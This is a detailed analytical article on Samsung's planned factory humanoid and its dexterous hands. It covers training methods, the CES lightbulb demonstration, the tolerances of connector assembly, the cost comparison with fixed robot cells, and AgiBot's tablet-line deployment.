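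A useful accuracy specification would give the fingertip's error both unloaded and while pressing on something, because a flexible finger that reaches the right point in free air may bend away from it on contact. It would also state whether the figure covers the fingers alone or the whole arm. Fingers accurate to 0.1 mm are of limited use on an arm that is off by 1 mm, unless the robot can correct the error by sight or touch.

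The speeds at which the hand opens and closes its fingers and turns a part within its grasp are also undisclosed. On a line with a 9.6-second cycle, a hand that takes three seconds to reorient a connector uses almost a third of the cycle. The hand's weight reduces the load the arm can carry. If an arm can lift 3 kg and the hand weighs 1 kg, 2 kg remain for the part and any tool.

Durability may be the hardest of these to judge from a demonstration. Honda reports that its hand completed more than 450,000 test cycles. At 3,000 repetitions a shift, a hand that closes once per repetition would reach 450,000 cycles in 150 shifts, or 50 days of round-the-clock work. If it closes five times per repetition, it would reach that number in ten days. Honda's hand may last longer, since the figure counts cycles completed rather than cycles to failure. The cables of the Utah/MIT hand reportedly lasted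 six million cycles, or about 22 months at one cycle per repetition and 9,000 repetitions a day.

Samsung has given no price for the hand or the robot. If each of the 40 hand motors cost $50 with its gears and controller, they would add $2,000 to the cost of the robot, before sensors, structure or assembly. A factory would also need to know the price of a replacement finger and how long it takes to fit, because a cheap hand that stops the line every few weeks could cost more over time than a durable one.

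## How the hands are trained, and what the lightbulb demonstration tests

Samsung has not explained how it trains its robot, and press accounts of the training are only a sentence or two long. Kim writes that the robot learns from human movements and practices repeatedly in virtual environments, which makes its motions natural. IT之家's *三星自研人形机器人将于CES 2027首秀，主打“进厂打工”能力* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korean newspaper report, gives nearly the same description.

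Samsung may train the hands this way, but neither account makes that clear. Engineers often use the same combination to teach whole-body movement. They record a person walking or reaching, and a simulated robot practises copying the recording without falling over. "Natural motions" describes the resulting movement at least as well as it describes fitting a connector.

### Imitation and virtual practice

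Imitation learning means training a robot to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. Each recording pairs the robot's camera and sensor readings at each moment with the movement the person made next. Training adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar readings. The most useful recordings come from a person wearing tracking gloves to steer the robot's own hands. Video of people working is cheaper and far more plentiful, but it doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed, and human hands are shaped differently from the robot's.

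Demonstrations teach the robot a sensible way to do the job, such as which end of a part to pick up and where to put the thumb. They help less when something goes wrong. If the hand drifts two millimetres from the recorded path, the cameras show a scene that was rare in training, so the next movement is a little worse and the errors build up. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to correct one.

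Simulation can supply that practice. The software moves a virtual hand, receives a score for the result, and gradually uses high-scoring movements more often. Mistakes do not damage any equipment, and a thousand virtual hands running at normal speed accumulate 24,000 hours of practice a day. Engineers can also change the part's weight, position and slipperiness between attempts, so the robot does not learn to depend on one set of conditions.

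But simulators are least accurate when objects touch. They calculate motion in time steps, often about a thousandth of a second long. A fingertip moving at 100 mm per second travels 0.1 mm in one step, so it can end up 0.1 mm inside a part before the program detects the contact. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre, that overlap would produce a force of 100 newtons and throw a small part across the virtual table. Programmers prevent this by making the surfaces softer than real ones, or by calculating a push just large enough to keep the objects apart. With either approximation, the robot may learn a movement that works only in the simulator.

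Friction is also hard to simulate. A gripped part slides when the sideways force on it exceeds the grip force multiplied by the friction coefficient, which varies with dust, oil, humidity and fingertip wear. Near that limit, an error of a few per cent in the simulated coefficient can make the difference between holding a part and dropping it. The simulation must also account for soft fingertips that flatten as they press and screw threads that touch their sockets in many places at once. Teams that train robots in simulation therefore usually need some real recordings as well.

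### What the Gumi data factory would record

Samsung is setting up a data factory and a pilot production line in Gumi, a South Korean city where it makes phones, according to Kim. A data factory is a site where robots and people repeat tasks to record training data. TrendForce, citing ZDNet, reports that Samsung also plans to feed process data from its existing Gumi production into a robot training system.

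The reports don't list the data. Process data from a phone line could include the torque of each screwdriver, the force of each press and inspection results. These would be useful for training, because an inspection can reveal that a connector that looked seated was not. But a screwdriver's log doesn't show how fingers should pick up a screw, so Samsung also needs recordings of hands at work, preferably with fingertip forces. In July, *삼성전자, 로봇 추격전 시동…첫 무대는 'CES 2027'* (박, 2026) reported that Samsung would put humanoids on lines with little automation to gather such work data.

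LG has disclosed more about its own data factory in Seoul. *LG전자, '로봇 두뇌' 키우는 데이터팩토리 본격 가동⋯내년 50만시간 확보* (황, 2026) reports that robots there carry, stack and assemble parts in a replica of LG's washing-machine plant in Tennessee, while LG records video and movements. The robots repeat each task under varied conditions because they have to reassess the situation when an object's position or shape, the lighting or the order of work changes. LG also uses Nvidia software to generate virtual variations of the recordings. It aims to have 100,000 hours of real and virtual data combined by the end of 2026 and about 500,000 a year later. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it is virtual, because virtual data has the weaknesses of simulated contact.

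LG will also open the site to start-ups and universities and release 60,000 hours of jointly produced movement data for free, according to 안 (2026) in *"로봇 상용화 지원사격"…LG전자 6만시간 개방·정부 전주기 전략 시동*. 안 calls the shortage of training data the biggest obstacle to selling AI robots.

Shared recordings can teach general skills such as reaching and grasping, but they are unlikely to include a phone connector inserted on only one side, or to show how the fingertip forces differ when it is inserted properly. Samsung's own recordings would supply these details, though Samsung would have to replace some of the recordings whenever a new phone model changed the parts. The Gumi site probably came too late to contribute much to the robot at CES, since TrendForce still described it as a plan in August.

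Samsung's IT affiliate, Samsung SDS, is also building an AI data centre in Gumi. *로봇 생산은 구미, 연산·관제는 SDS…삼성 휴머노이드 사업 밑그림* (이, 2026) describes the centre as part of the plans for the humanoid business, due to open in 2029. It will provide computing power, while the data factory will produce recordings.

### The three demonstrations planned for CES

Besides the lightbulb and the "finger dance", The Korea Daily expects the robot to sort objects and hand them over.

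The finger dance tests whether the fingers can move independently. The clearest test would be bending the ring finger while the fingers beside it stay straight, which many people find difficult. The fingers touch nothing, so the dance does not test grip, touch or vision, and the robot could perform it by replaying recorded movements.

Sorting tests whether the robot can recognise objects and choose a suitable grip for each. It is the closest of the three to picking loose parts from a bin, if the objects vary and are not in a fixed arrangement. The hard part of a handover is knowing when to let go. If the robot lets go too early, the object falls, and if it lets go too late, the person has to tug. To time this well, the robot has to feel that the person has taken the weight.

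The lightbulb demonstration combines more skills than either of the other two demonstrations. It requires less precision than The Korea Daily suggests in calling it a direct test of "industrial-grade precision". A standard American bulb has a base 26 mm wide and moves about 3.6 mm deeper with each turn, compared with about 0.3 mm for a small phone screw. The bulb's thread is also loose and rounded so that people can fit it without looking.

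### How to screw in a lightbulb

The robot first has to line up the bulb with the socket. Its hand and the bulb block much of the cameras' view, as in the connector example earlier. If the bulb tilts by about eight degrees, the thread on one side can catch the wrong groove, because the grooves are 3.6 mm apart and the base is 26 mm wide. The bulb then jams after a fraction of a turn. People avoid this by turning the bulb backwards until they feel it drop slightly, then turning it forwards. The drop means that the starts of the two threads have just passed each other. A robot can do the same if it can sense the drop.

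Next the robot has to turn the bulb without letting it slip. Suppose two fingertips press on opposite sides, each with the same grip force. Each can resist a sideways force equal to the friction coefficient times the grip force, and each acts at half the bulb's diameter from the centre. Adding the two gives:

maximum torque = friction coefficient × grip force × bulb diameter

The table applies this to a bulb 60 mm wide, using illustrative assumptions of 0.1 newton-metres of torque to turn the bulb, 0.3 newton-metres to tighten it at the end, and a grip force of 60 newtons to break the glass.

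| Surface of the bulb | Friction coefficient | Grip needed to turn it | Grip needed to tighten it | Margin between slipping and breaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean and dry | 0.5 | 3 N | 10 N | 50 N |
| Dusty | 0.2 | 8 N | 25 N | 35 N |
| Oily | 0.1 | 17 N | 50 N | 10 N |

A grip of 20 newtons would tighten the clean bulb but slip on the dusty one. A constant 55 newtons would work for all three but would always be within 5 newtons of breaking the glass. A better method is to start gently and squeeze harder when the fingertips sense slipping.

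Pushing the bulb into the socket uses some of the friction needed to turn it. At 10 newtons of grip on the clean bulb, each fingertip can apply up to 5 newtons along the surface before slipping. If each also pushes the bulb downwards with 3 newtons, only 4 remain for turning it, since the two forces act at right angles (3² + 4² = 5²). The maximum torque falls from 0.3 to 0.24 newton-metres, and the bulb slips before it is tight. More fingers help because they can supply the same total grip with less pressure at each point.

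The type of bulb also affects what the demonstration tests. Many LED bulbs have a plastic shell, which would make crushing much less likely. Using one would test whether the robot grips firmly enough, but would barely test whether it grips gently enough.

Fingers can turn a bulb only so far before they must let go and grip it again. If the bulb needs five turns and the fingers manage 90 degrees at a time, the job takes 20 strokes. Until the thread has caught properly, the bulb may tip when the fingers open. Small failure rates add up over 20 strokes, as in the 20-step factory job earlier. A robot can avoid most of these regrasps by holding the bulb still in its fingers and rotating its wrist, but this would show much less about the hand. The Korea Daily expects the wrist and fingers to turn together.

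Finally, the robot has to stop turning when the base reaches the bottom of the socket. The torque rises at that point, and turning much further can damage the bulb or make it hard to remove. This is easier than most factory work if the lamp's power is on, because the bulb lights up when the contacts meet. A phone screw gives no such signal, so a factory would normally use an electric screwdriver that stops at a set torque.

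### How T-Rex did with a lightbulb

The Korea Daily compares Samsung's plan with T-Rex, a robot-control model. The newspaper attributes the model to Nvidia and Panasonic and says researchers presented it at CoRL, a robot-learning conference. The University of California, Berkeley led the work, with researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and elsewhere (Niu, Liu and colleagues, *T-Rex*, 2026). Only one of the paper's 34 authors lists Panasonic as an employer.

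The team used a Vega-1, a two-armed robot from Dexmate, with its wheels, torso and head fixed in place. Each of its Sharpa Wave hands has 22 degrees of freedom, slightly more than the 20 motors reported for Samsung's hand. The robot had one camera on its head and one on each wrist. A sensor in every fingertip measured three forces, three torques and how the soft surface deformed.

The model was trained on three kinds of recordings, without simulation. It first learned from 22,889 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of people using their hands. It then learned from 100 hours of recordings with touch data, which people made by steering the robot with gloves and wrist trackers. Finally, it learned from about 100 demonstrations of each test task. One part of the model plans movements from camera images, and a faster part corrects them by touch, with four touch updates for each new plan.

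Niu and colleagues tested the robot on 12 tasks, 16 times each, and changed the positions and angles of the objects between trials. The tasks included turning a page, moving an egg, sorting mahjong tiles by feel and opening a padlock with a key. T-Rex averaged 65 out of 100, compared with 35 for the best competing model. Its lowest score was 35, on the lightbulb task, where the best competitors scored 18.

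The paper calls these figures success rates, but they include partial credit. In the bulb task, the robot earned 10% for picking up the bulb, 20% for passing it to the other hand and 10% for steadying the socket. It earned another 40% for engaging the thread and the last 20% for fully seating the bulb so that it lit. A robot that completed the first three steps in every trial but never engaged the thread would score 40%, more than T-Rex did. If a lit bulb always earned full marks, T-Rex could have lit the bulb in at most five of 16 trials, and it may have lit it in none.

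The team also retrained the model without parts of its data. With neither the human video nor the 100 hours of robot recordings, it scored 5 on the bulb task. Adding only the robot recordings raised the score to 9, adding only the video raised it to 20, and adding both raised it to 35. Removing touch from the full model lowered the score from 35 to 20. With sixteen trials, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but removing touch also lowered the scores on all five other tasks in the comparison.

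Touch sensors alone are not enough, however. When Niu and colleagues simply added touch readings to a well-known vision-based model, its bulb score dropped from 11 to 0. If Samsung's hand has tactile sensors, how the company trains the robot to use them will matter as much as the hardware.

In the lightbulb failure that the paper analyses, the right hand bumped the bulb against the socket's base and never got it in. Niu and colleagues blame imprecise visual alignment and movements that were too fast. The failure came before the robot had to turn the bulb, so better grip control would not have prevented it. In other tasks, a key slipped out of the fingers, an egg missed its place in the tray, and the robot squeezed out too much toothpaste. The team attributes the misplaced egg to the robot meeting a situation its recordings didn't cover, the weakness of imitation described above.

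Niu and colleagues suggest adding trial-and-error practice for long tasks with tight tolerances, where people struggle to demonstrate the movement through gloves. Samsung's reported combination of imitation and virtual practice could help with such tasks if the simulated contact is realistic enough.

Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher and co-author, said T-Rex is aimed at contact events that cameras struggle to capture, such as a USB connector settling into a port, according to humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA and Berkeley open source T-Rex tactile robot model*. None of the 12 tasks involves a connector. The closest is the key and padlock task, where T-Rex scored 47, a score that also includes partial credit.

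### What an audience at CES could not tell

The Korea Daily does not report whether the robot will screw in the bulb on its own. A person wearing gloves backstage could control it, as people did to record the T-Rex data, and the movements might look the same to the audience. In that case, the operator, not the robot, would be judging where the socket is and noticing when the bulb slips.

One successful attempt is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds seven times out of ten will probably succeed on stage, and staff can rehearse until the lighting and the lamp's position suit it. Even if Samsung counted every attempt and the robot succeeded 30 times in a row over the four days of the show, that would establish with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above about 90%. An edited video is weaker evidence because viewers can't know how many takes came before it.

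A single bulb in a fixed lamp would also not show whether the robot can handle new objects and positions. The demonstration would reveal more if Samsung let a visitor move the lamp a few centimetres, tilt it slightly and hand the robot a bulb of a different size.

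## The factory and electronics-assembly tasks Samsung is aiming at

In a statement from Barcelona on 1 March 2026, ten months before the planned debut at CES, Samsung (2026) described the work it wants factory robots to do and announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. Most of the statement is about software, namely digital twins (virtual copies of a factory for testing changes in advance) and AI agents that manage quality, production and logistics. It sets no minimum number of robots, so a factory could meet the description with very few.

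The passage on robots lists four types. Operating Robots run production lines and look after facilities, Logistics Robots move materials, and Assembly Robots do "precision manufacturing tasks". Environmental Safety Robots go where people have limited access or would be in danger. Samsung calls its factory robots "humanoid and task-specialized" but doesn't specify which types will be humanoid. An Assembly Robot could be the new humanoid or a fixed arm with a gripper made for one part.

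Some later accounts are bolder than the English statement. In the iNews24 article of 29 November, 박 summarises the plan as gradually introducing humanoid manufacturing robots in every production process. Roh came close to that version on 3 July, when he told a regional investment meeting that traditional factories were becoming AI-based factories centred on humanoid robots, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자 노태문 "휴머노이드·AI에 60조 투자…영남 제조혁신"*. The remark was partly a sales pitch, since in the same speech Roh asked the government for incentives and a special zone for the robot industry.

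### The tasks in press reports

The Korea Daily gives the most specific description of these tasks. It attributes Samsung's interest in robot hands to phone production, which requires picking up tiny components, orienting them and placing them accurately in tight spaces. It adds that this work has historically been difficult to do with standard automation.

Placement machines already put components smaller than a grain of rice on circuit boards, tens of thousands an hour, with errors of a few hundredths of a millimetre. They can do this because the components arrive on tape, all facing the same way, and the board is flat and rigid. Hands are more useful later, in final assembly, where workers fit cameras, speakers, batteries and ribbon cables into a frame and fasten them.

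MoneyToday reported in August that humanoids need skilled hands for assembly, inspection and tool use. This describes industrial humanoids in general and is not Samsung's own list of jobs. The three jobs differ a lot in difficulty. Inspection may only require turning a finished phone in front of a camera, whereas tool use can mean holding a screwdriver upright on a screw less than 2 mm wide.

Samsung reportedly wants to start using the robots on production lines with little automation, partly to collect training data. ETNews reporter 이 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 분산된 로봇 역량 결집…삼성전자, 로봇 기반 AI 자율공장 전환 가속*, expects the RX office to concentrate on precision and versatility, so that Samsung can use robots widely in its chip, phone and appliance factories. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spent about three hours at the office on 27 October, a month before the board's visit. Newsis's *로봇에 모이는 삼성의 기술력* (2026)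 reports that Lee reviewed precise manipulation with the robot's arms and hands, but does not name a task.

As of 6 December 2026, Samsung has not published a list of workstations, so it is unclear whether the robot's first job will be carrying trays between machines, which it could do with a simple gripper, or fitting parts into phones.

### Seating a ribbon connector

Like the camera module in the earlier example, parts such as the battery and screen connect to a phone's main board by ribbon. A worker usually presses the plug at the ribbon's end straight down into its socket. Samsung has not published the tolerances or forces for its lines, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the plug is 6.5 mm long and 2 mm wide and has 30 contacts in two rows. Sloping edges on the socket guide the plug into place if it is no more than 0.2 mm off.

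Twisting the plug uses up part of the same allowance. Its ends are 3.25 mm from its centre, so each degree of twist moves them sideways by almost 0.06 mm. If the plug is already 0.1 mm off centre, it can twist about 1.8 degrees before one end lands on the rim. An arm's positioning error of 1 mm is five times the allowance.

If each of a plug's 30 contacts takes 0.5 newtons to seat, the whole plug takes 15 newtons. In Deng and colleagues' recordings, seating took ten times as much force as aligning, so the robot should feel for the socket with only about 1.5 newtons. If a bent ribbon pushes back with 0.3 newtons, a fifth of that, the robot may mistake the push for contact with the socket's rim.

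The position of the fingertip also matters. Suppose the plug has two rows of contacts 1.5 mm apart, and each row needs 7.5 newtons to seat. A push of 15 newtons midway between them seats both. If the push is 0.25 mm off center, the nearer row receives 10 newtons and the other only 5, so the plug goes in on one side. To seat both rows from there, the robot would have to press with 22.5 newtons, putting 15 on the nearer row, twice what it needs.

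Choosing the arm's stiffness involves another compromise. At 100 newtons per millimetre, moving 0.1 mm too far after the plug reaches the bottom adds 10 newtons of force. At 2 newtons per millimetre, the same error adds only 0.2 newtons, but the controller must aim 7.5 mm below the plug's surface to press with 15 newtons. If the fingertip slips off, it may travel most of that distance into the neighbouring components.

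A special-purpose machine avoids much of this by clamping the board, holding the ribbon in a guide and pressing with a flat tip the size of the plug. A humanoid could pick up a small tool with a similar tip to help it press evenly, but it would still have to find the plug and control the ribbon.

### Trials in 2027 and production at Gumi

The first factory trials are due in 2027, according to two reports from 30 November. In *삼성·현대차·LG 휴머노이드 삼국지···공장 투입이 승부처*, 이 (2026) writes for Newsway that Samsung will run a proof of concept, which tests whether a method works before a factory depends on it, at manufacturing and logistics sites of its DX division, which makes phones, televisions and home appliances. In *삼성, 갤럭시 제조 기술로 로봇 양산 도전…내년 자체 공장서 실증*, 조 (2026) also reports trials in Samsung's own factories in 2027 and mentions smartphones and televisions in connection with the second half of the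 year.

Neither report identifies a factory or a production line. Logistics would be an easier start than assembly, because setting a tray down 5 mm out of place usually does no harm. A successful warehouse trial would be weak evidence that the robot's hands can assemble phones.

The Newsway report also describes HR as the industrial model and HE as the model for research and entertainment. If that is correct, only one of the two robots is meant for factories, and it may not be the one that performs the "finger dance" at CES. Nothing published connects these roles to the compact and human-sized robots in The Korea Herald's report, so they may or may not match.

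Gumi, with its phone plant and planned data factory, is a plausible place for the phone trials. However, Samsung makes most of its phones in Vietnam and India, where wages are lower and a robot saves less money per hour. As Kim notes, the 2030 plan covers factories in South Korea and abroad, so a robot that pays for itself only in Gumi would not be enough.

Samsung also plans to mass-produce humanoids at Gumi. In the July speech, Roh announced that Samsung Electronics and Samsung SDS would invest 19 trillion won (roughly $13 billion) there in humanoid production, an AI-based factory and an AI data centre. 박 gives no breakdown, and data centres are expensive, so the robots' share could be small.

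Reports use different names for the Gumi facilities. MoneyToday's *Samsung and LG to clash with 'secret weapons'* (2026) describes a production line for humanoids, while Kim describes a "manufacturing pilot line". A pilot line could build robots in small numbers or be a place where robots practise making phones. The Korea Daily refers to a "massive production line", probably a mistranslation of the Korean term for a mass-production line. None of these articles gives an opening date or an annual output.

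At CES 2026, Roh gave no dates for the later sales to businesses and consumers. 박 expects the schedule for putting robots into factories to become more specific after CES 2027. 이 of ETNews thinks Samsung will probably supply robots to companies worldwide alongside its subsidiary Rainbow Robotics, which already sells humanoids and collaborative arms.

Starting in its own factories is practical for Samsung because it knows the workstations, can keep production data private and can stop a trial without upsetting a customer. But Roh heads both the DX division, whose factories would test the robot, and the RX office, which is developing it, so a favourable assessment at those factories would be less convincing than a repeat order from an outside manufacturer that had compared the robot with alternatives.

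### Trials with other companies' robots

Samsung companies have already tried general-purpose robots at industrial sites, but these were not the RX office's humanoid. Samsung SDS, the group's IT affiliate, organised the trials. It uses RX to mean "robotics transformation", so headlines about "Samsung's RX business" can refer to either the SDS programme or the RX office.

Samsung SDS (2026) presented the results to other Samsung companies in Mountain View, California, on 31 August and 1 September. Its partner Walden Robotics, founded by researchers from the Toyota Research Institute, had tested a general-purpose robot for Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes electronic components, and SEMES, which makes chip-production equipment. The robot handled parts and replaced consumables, the supplies that machines use up or wear out. For high-precision work at companies such as Samsung Display, Samsung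 SDS tried dexterous manipulation technology from a start-up it identifies only as "Company G". A third partner, RoboForce, worked on rough outdoor jobs for Samsung's shipbuilding and plant-engineering companies.

Samsung SDS concluded that the technology was feasible, but it did not publish success rates, cycle times or the number of attempts. It describes on-site testing at the affiliates as the next step. These trials show that Samsung's factories have jobs for which managers would consider a general-purpose robot, but not that the humanoid planned for CES can do them.

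In *Samsung to Replace Production Lines with Robots*, Han (2026) reports on the same programme from a Samsung SDS conference in Seoul. Ahn Dae-jung, head of the company's digital factory business, said that Samsung SDS had built more than 1,000 production lines for Samsung's manufacturing companies. It will give priority to the lines that depend heavily on manual labour. The chief executive, Lee Jun-hee, added that robots alone would not be enough and that their quality on the factory floor had to reach human standards. That target is less exact than Hauser's 99.99%, and possibly lower, since people make mistakes too.

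For delicate manual work, Samsung SDS plans to use hands from a Chinese manufacturer that Han calls Wuji Hand. Ahn praised the cost and quality of Chinese robot hands. The RX office's hand may therefore have to compete with an imported one in Samsung's own factories. Samsung SDS also plans to release software in 2027 that coordinates robots from different manufacturers on one site, which would make it easier for a factory to mix them.

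### Maintenance in chip factories

Samsung's chip division has a separate robotics team that reports to the division's head of global manufacturing and infrastructure, according to ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026). The team plans to choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using robots in its factories in 2028. Several South Korean robot makers are preparing to take part.

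Chip factories already move silicon wafers between machines automatically, but ETNews notes that people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings. In *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, Wang (2026) expects the first target to be preventive maintenance (servicing machines before they break down).

This work demands different things of a robot than phone assembly does. A technician may spend an hour opening a machine, replacing a worn part and closing it again, then not repeat the job for weeks. Without a ten-second cycle to keep up with, the robot has time to look again or call an engineer, but it has to get far more steps right. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes without an error only 37% of the time. It must also shed almost no dust, because a single particle can ruin a chip.

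At a conference held by the chip designer Nvidia in March, Yongho Song, who heads the AI centre of Samsung's chip division, played a video showing how the division might use a humanoid. In it, a wheeled robot brought parts to a faulty machine, and a waiting humanoid took the parts and inspected the equipment. The video illustrated a roadmap and was not a recording of a robot at work in a factory. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) reports Song as saying that the overall system, which includes AI agents that diagnose faults and a virtual copy of a factory in Pyeongtaek, cuts the time to restore production to about a third. Song did not give the humanoid's share of the gain.

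### Does the work need a humanoid?

The main argument for a humanoid is that factory workstations are already built for people. The benches, shelves, doors and hand tools suit a roughly human-sized body, so the owner can install the robot without rebuilding the line. A person can also take over at the same bench if the robot breaks down. This is harder with a fixed robot cell, which often has an arm and safety fence where the worker used to stand.

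A humanoid could also split its time between jobs. Suppose three stations each need 20 minutes of work an hour. Three fixed arms would each be idle two thirds of the time, while one mobile robot could serve all three stations if it worked at a person's speed and moved quickly between them.

*지능형로봇이 바꾸는 산업현장* (2026), an issue brief from Samil PwC's research institute, supports part of this argument. According to the brief, automation has replaced repetitive work, but people still check conditions, judge faults and make adjustments. It also describes factories with fewer workers making more kinds of products in smaller batches. However, the brief is about intelligent robots in general, and a wheeled base with one arm could do some of the same work.

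The case against a humanoid is strongest for the precise, repetitive tasks that Samsung emphasises. A fixed arm has fewer joints, draws power from the wall, can repeat the same short path all day and has a base that is bolted down. If a standing robot's torso sways by 0.05 degrees, a hand one metre from the hip moves almost 0.9 mm, more than four times the allowance in the connector example. The robot can reduce this error by resting its forearm on the bench, which restricts its reach, or by using cameras to correct its hand position, which takes time.

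Special grippers are usually faster than hands as well. A suction cup can lift a flat part in a fraction of a second, and the robot doesn't have to plan where to put five fingers. The cup has no joints to wear out, and a technician can replace it in a minute. Factories can also fit an arm with a coupling that swaps grippers automatically, which gives the arm some of a hand's versatility at a much lower cost.

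Supporters of humanoids reply that the arm is only part of the cost of a fixed cell, which also needs new trays, grippers and programs when the product changes. Samsung has published no costs for either option, so the table uses invented figures to illustrate the comparison. A fixed cell costs $60,000, plus $30,000 for each product change. A humanoid costs $150,000, plus $5,000 for each change. If the humanoid is half as fast as the fixed cell, the factory needs two, but it pays for each change's training only once because both robots can run the same software.

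| Changes of product | Fixed cell | Humanoid at the same speed | Two humanoids at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $180,000 | $170,000 | $320,000 |
| 10 | $360,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |

A humanoid that works as fast as the fixed cell becomes cheaper than the cell at the fourth product change. Two humanoids working at half that speed become cheaper at the tenth. With two product changes a year, that would take two years for the single humanoid and five for the pair. The table leaves out the costs of repairs, electricity and failed parts, and including them would probably favour the fixed cell.

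The result depends heavily on the cost of retraining. If each change costs $25,000 instead of $5,000, even the faster humanoid needs 18 changes, or nine years, to break even. Retraining for precise work is unlikely to be cheap, since Deng and colleagues' system still failed more than half the time with a computer part that was new to it. Nobody has shown what it would cost to raise that success rate to 99.99%.

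Samsung could still have a reason to use humanoids before they are competitive. A slow robot on a manual line produces recordings that help train the next version, and Samsung can count some of the expense as research. An outside customer would have less reason to buy a slow robot, so the early ones may stay in Samsung's factories for some time, even if the trials go well.

For many jobs, the best choice may be a compromise, such as two arms with skilled hands on a wheeled base. This robot could move between benches, change tasks, and press a connector without having to balance. It could also lock its wheels or clamp itself to the bench. Legs would help mainly on stairs or steps, or in gaps too narrow for a stable base, but phone assembly lines usually have level floors.

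## Rival robots in electronics plants: testing tablets and moving crates

Two-armed robots on wheels were already working in an electronics factory when Samsung's directors watched the demonstration in November. AgiBot (2026), a robot maker in Shanghai, announced in April 2026 that several of its G2 robots had joined a tablet production line in Nanchang, in south-eastern China. The factory belongs to Longcheer Technology, which designs and makes devices for other brands. Samsung Electronics is one of Longcheer's customers, according to *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026), but AgiBot didn't say in its announcement whose tablets the robots handle.

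### Loading tablets in Nanchang

The robots serve test stations near the end of the line. A G2 picks a tablet off a moving conveyor and places it in a fixture for an automatic test. It then moves the tablet to the good or the defective units. AgiBot claims a 100% success rate for this sorting, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The robot exchanges messages with the test equipment, so it probably sorts tablets by the test result rather than judging them itself.

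Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes a robot with a wheeled base that can move in any direction, a waist with three degrees of freedom, and two arms with seven each. Torque sensors in the arm joints let the arms yield on contact, a form of the impedance control described earlier. AgiBot's announcement does not name the gripper. It gives the placement accuracy only as "millimeter-level", while the Shanghai article gives it as within 1 mm.

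AgiBot reported a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour, 19 to 20 seconds per operation, about 3,000 tablets a shift and a success rate over 99.9%, which would allow fewer than 3 failures in 3,000 tablets. But a nearly identical release on AgiBot's website gives the success rate as over 99%, which would allow fewer than 30. *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, Yi's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts it above 99.5%, which would allow fewer than 15.

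CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that one robot completed 2,283 tasks in a day without an error. That result alone shows only that the success rate is above about 99.87%, with 95% confidence.

### How many robots the 310 covers

At 19.5 seconds per operation, a robot that moves one tablet at a time handles about 185 an hour, so handling 310 an hour would take two robots. Yi nevertheless credits the 310 to a single robot and writes that it matched two human stations. That robot would have to finish a tablet every 11.6 seconds, perhaps by starting on the next one with its free arm. The 2,283 tasks also average less than 19.5 seconds, at 12.6 seconds each, but a "task" may be smaller than an "operation", for example unloading a tablet without loading the next.

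Later results suggest that two robots were assigned to each kind of test. From 23 to 28 June, AgiBot broadcast eight G2 robots working on the Longcheer line. AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks and an output of 17,625 tablets in just over 64 hours, or about 275 tablets an hour for the whole line. That works out to an average of 3.7 tasks per tablet, with each robot completing about 127 tasks an hour, or one every 28 seconds. Gasgoo lists four kinds of test in the broadcast. If two robots did each kind, each robot would have handled about 138 tablets an hour, close to the average of 127 tasks.

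The 310 figure is therefore more likely to be the line's best pace than one robot's output, although AgiBot has not published a breakdown. The figure of 3,000 tablets a shift also fits this reading, since Zhang reports that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., and 11 hours at 275 tablets an hour comes to 3,025. Those hours contradict the Shanghai article, which describes the June test as running 24 hours a day.

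### Success, stoppages and cost

AgiBot reported a 99.99% success rate for the six days, the figure Hauser says factories demand. That implies about six failures in 64,828 tasks, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least about 99.98%. Showing 99.99% with the same confidence would have required no more than two failures. The result is still much stronger evidence than anything available on Samsung's robot, although AgiBot counted the failures itself and has not explained what qualified as one.

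Zhang describes one problem in which a robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together and a person had to step in. The robot switched to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Engineers had fixed about 60 problems since December, including misread sensors that caused collisions. AgiBot said in an April release that lost time was under 4%, which could mean up to 26 minutes in an 11-hour shift. Gasgoo points out that the published material doesn't fully show how long the robots take to recover from faults or how many engineers work behind the scenes.

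The robots are also slower than people. AgiBot said in July that they reached 80% to 90% of a human worker's efficiency, according to the Chinese technology outlet Leitech (2026). Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that the key problem still to solve was matching human pace with very high reliability. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that one robot matched two human stations.

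Leitech estimates that a humanoid replacing two workers in an electronics plant saves 140,000 yuan a year in wages but costs 180,000 yuan in depreciation and maintenance. The owner would lose 40,000 yuan a year, roughly $6,000. If the wage figure covers only one shift, running the robot for a second shift would probably turn the loss into a profit.

The robots may have a cost advantage when products change. CnTechPost reports that retraining for a new product takes at most four hours and that the G2 needs no custom tooling. That costs far less than the retraining that made humanoids uncompetitive in the earlier illustration. But the four hours probably applies only to another tablet going through the same tests. According to the Shanghai article, the first workstation took about four months to set up and later copies took one to two weeks. Li said that engineers still have to train the robots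 for every new application.

AgiBot planned to have 100 robots in use by the third quarter of 2026. In late November, Gasgoo still reported eight at Longcheer and did not say whether AgiBot had met its target.

### From tablets to chips and phones

The G2 has also started work at a Shanghai factory of JCET, a chip packaging and testing company. It loads trays of chips into test machines and unloads them, with a placement accuracy of 0.7 mm and a cycle time under 25 seconds, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026). Chips can shift if the robot shakes the tray, so the arms have to move smoothly as well as stop in the right place.

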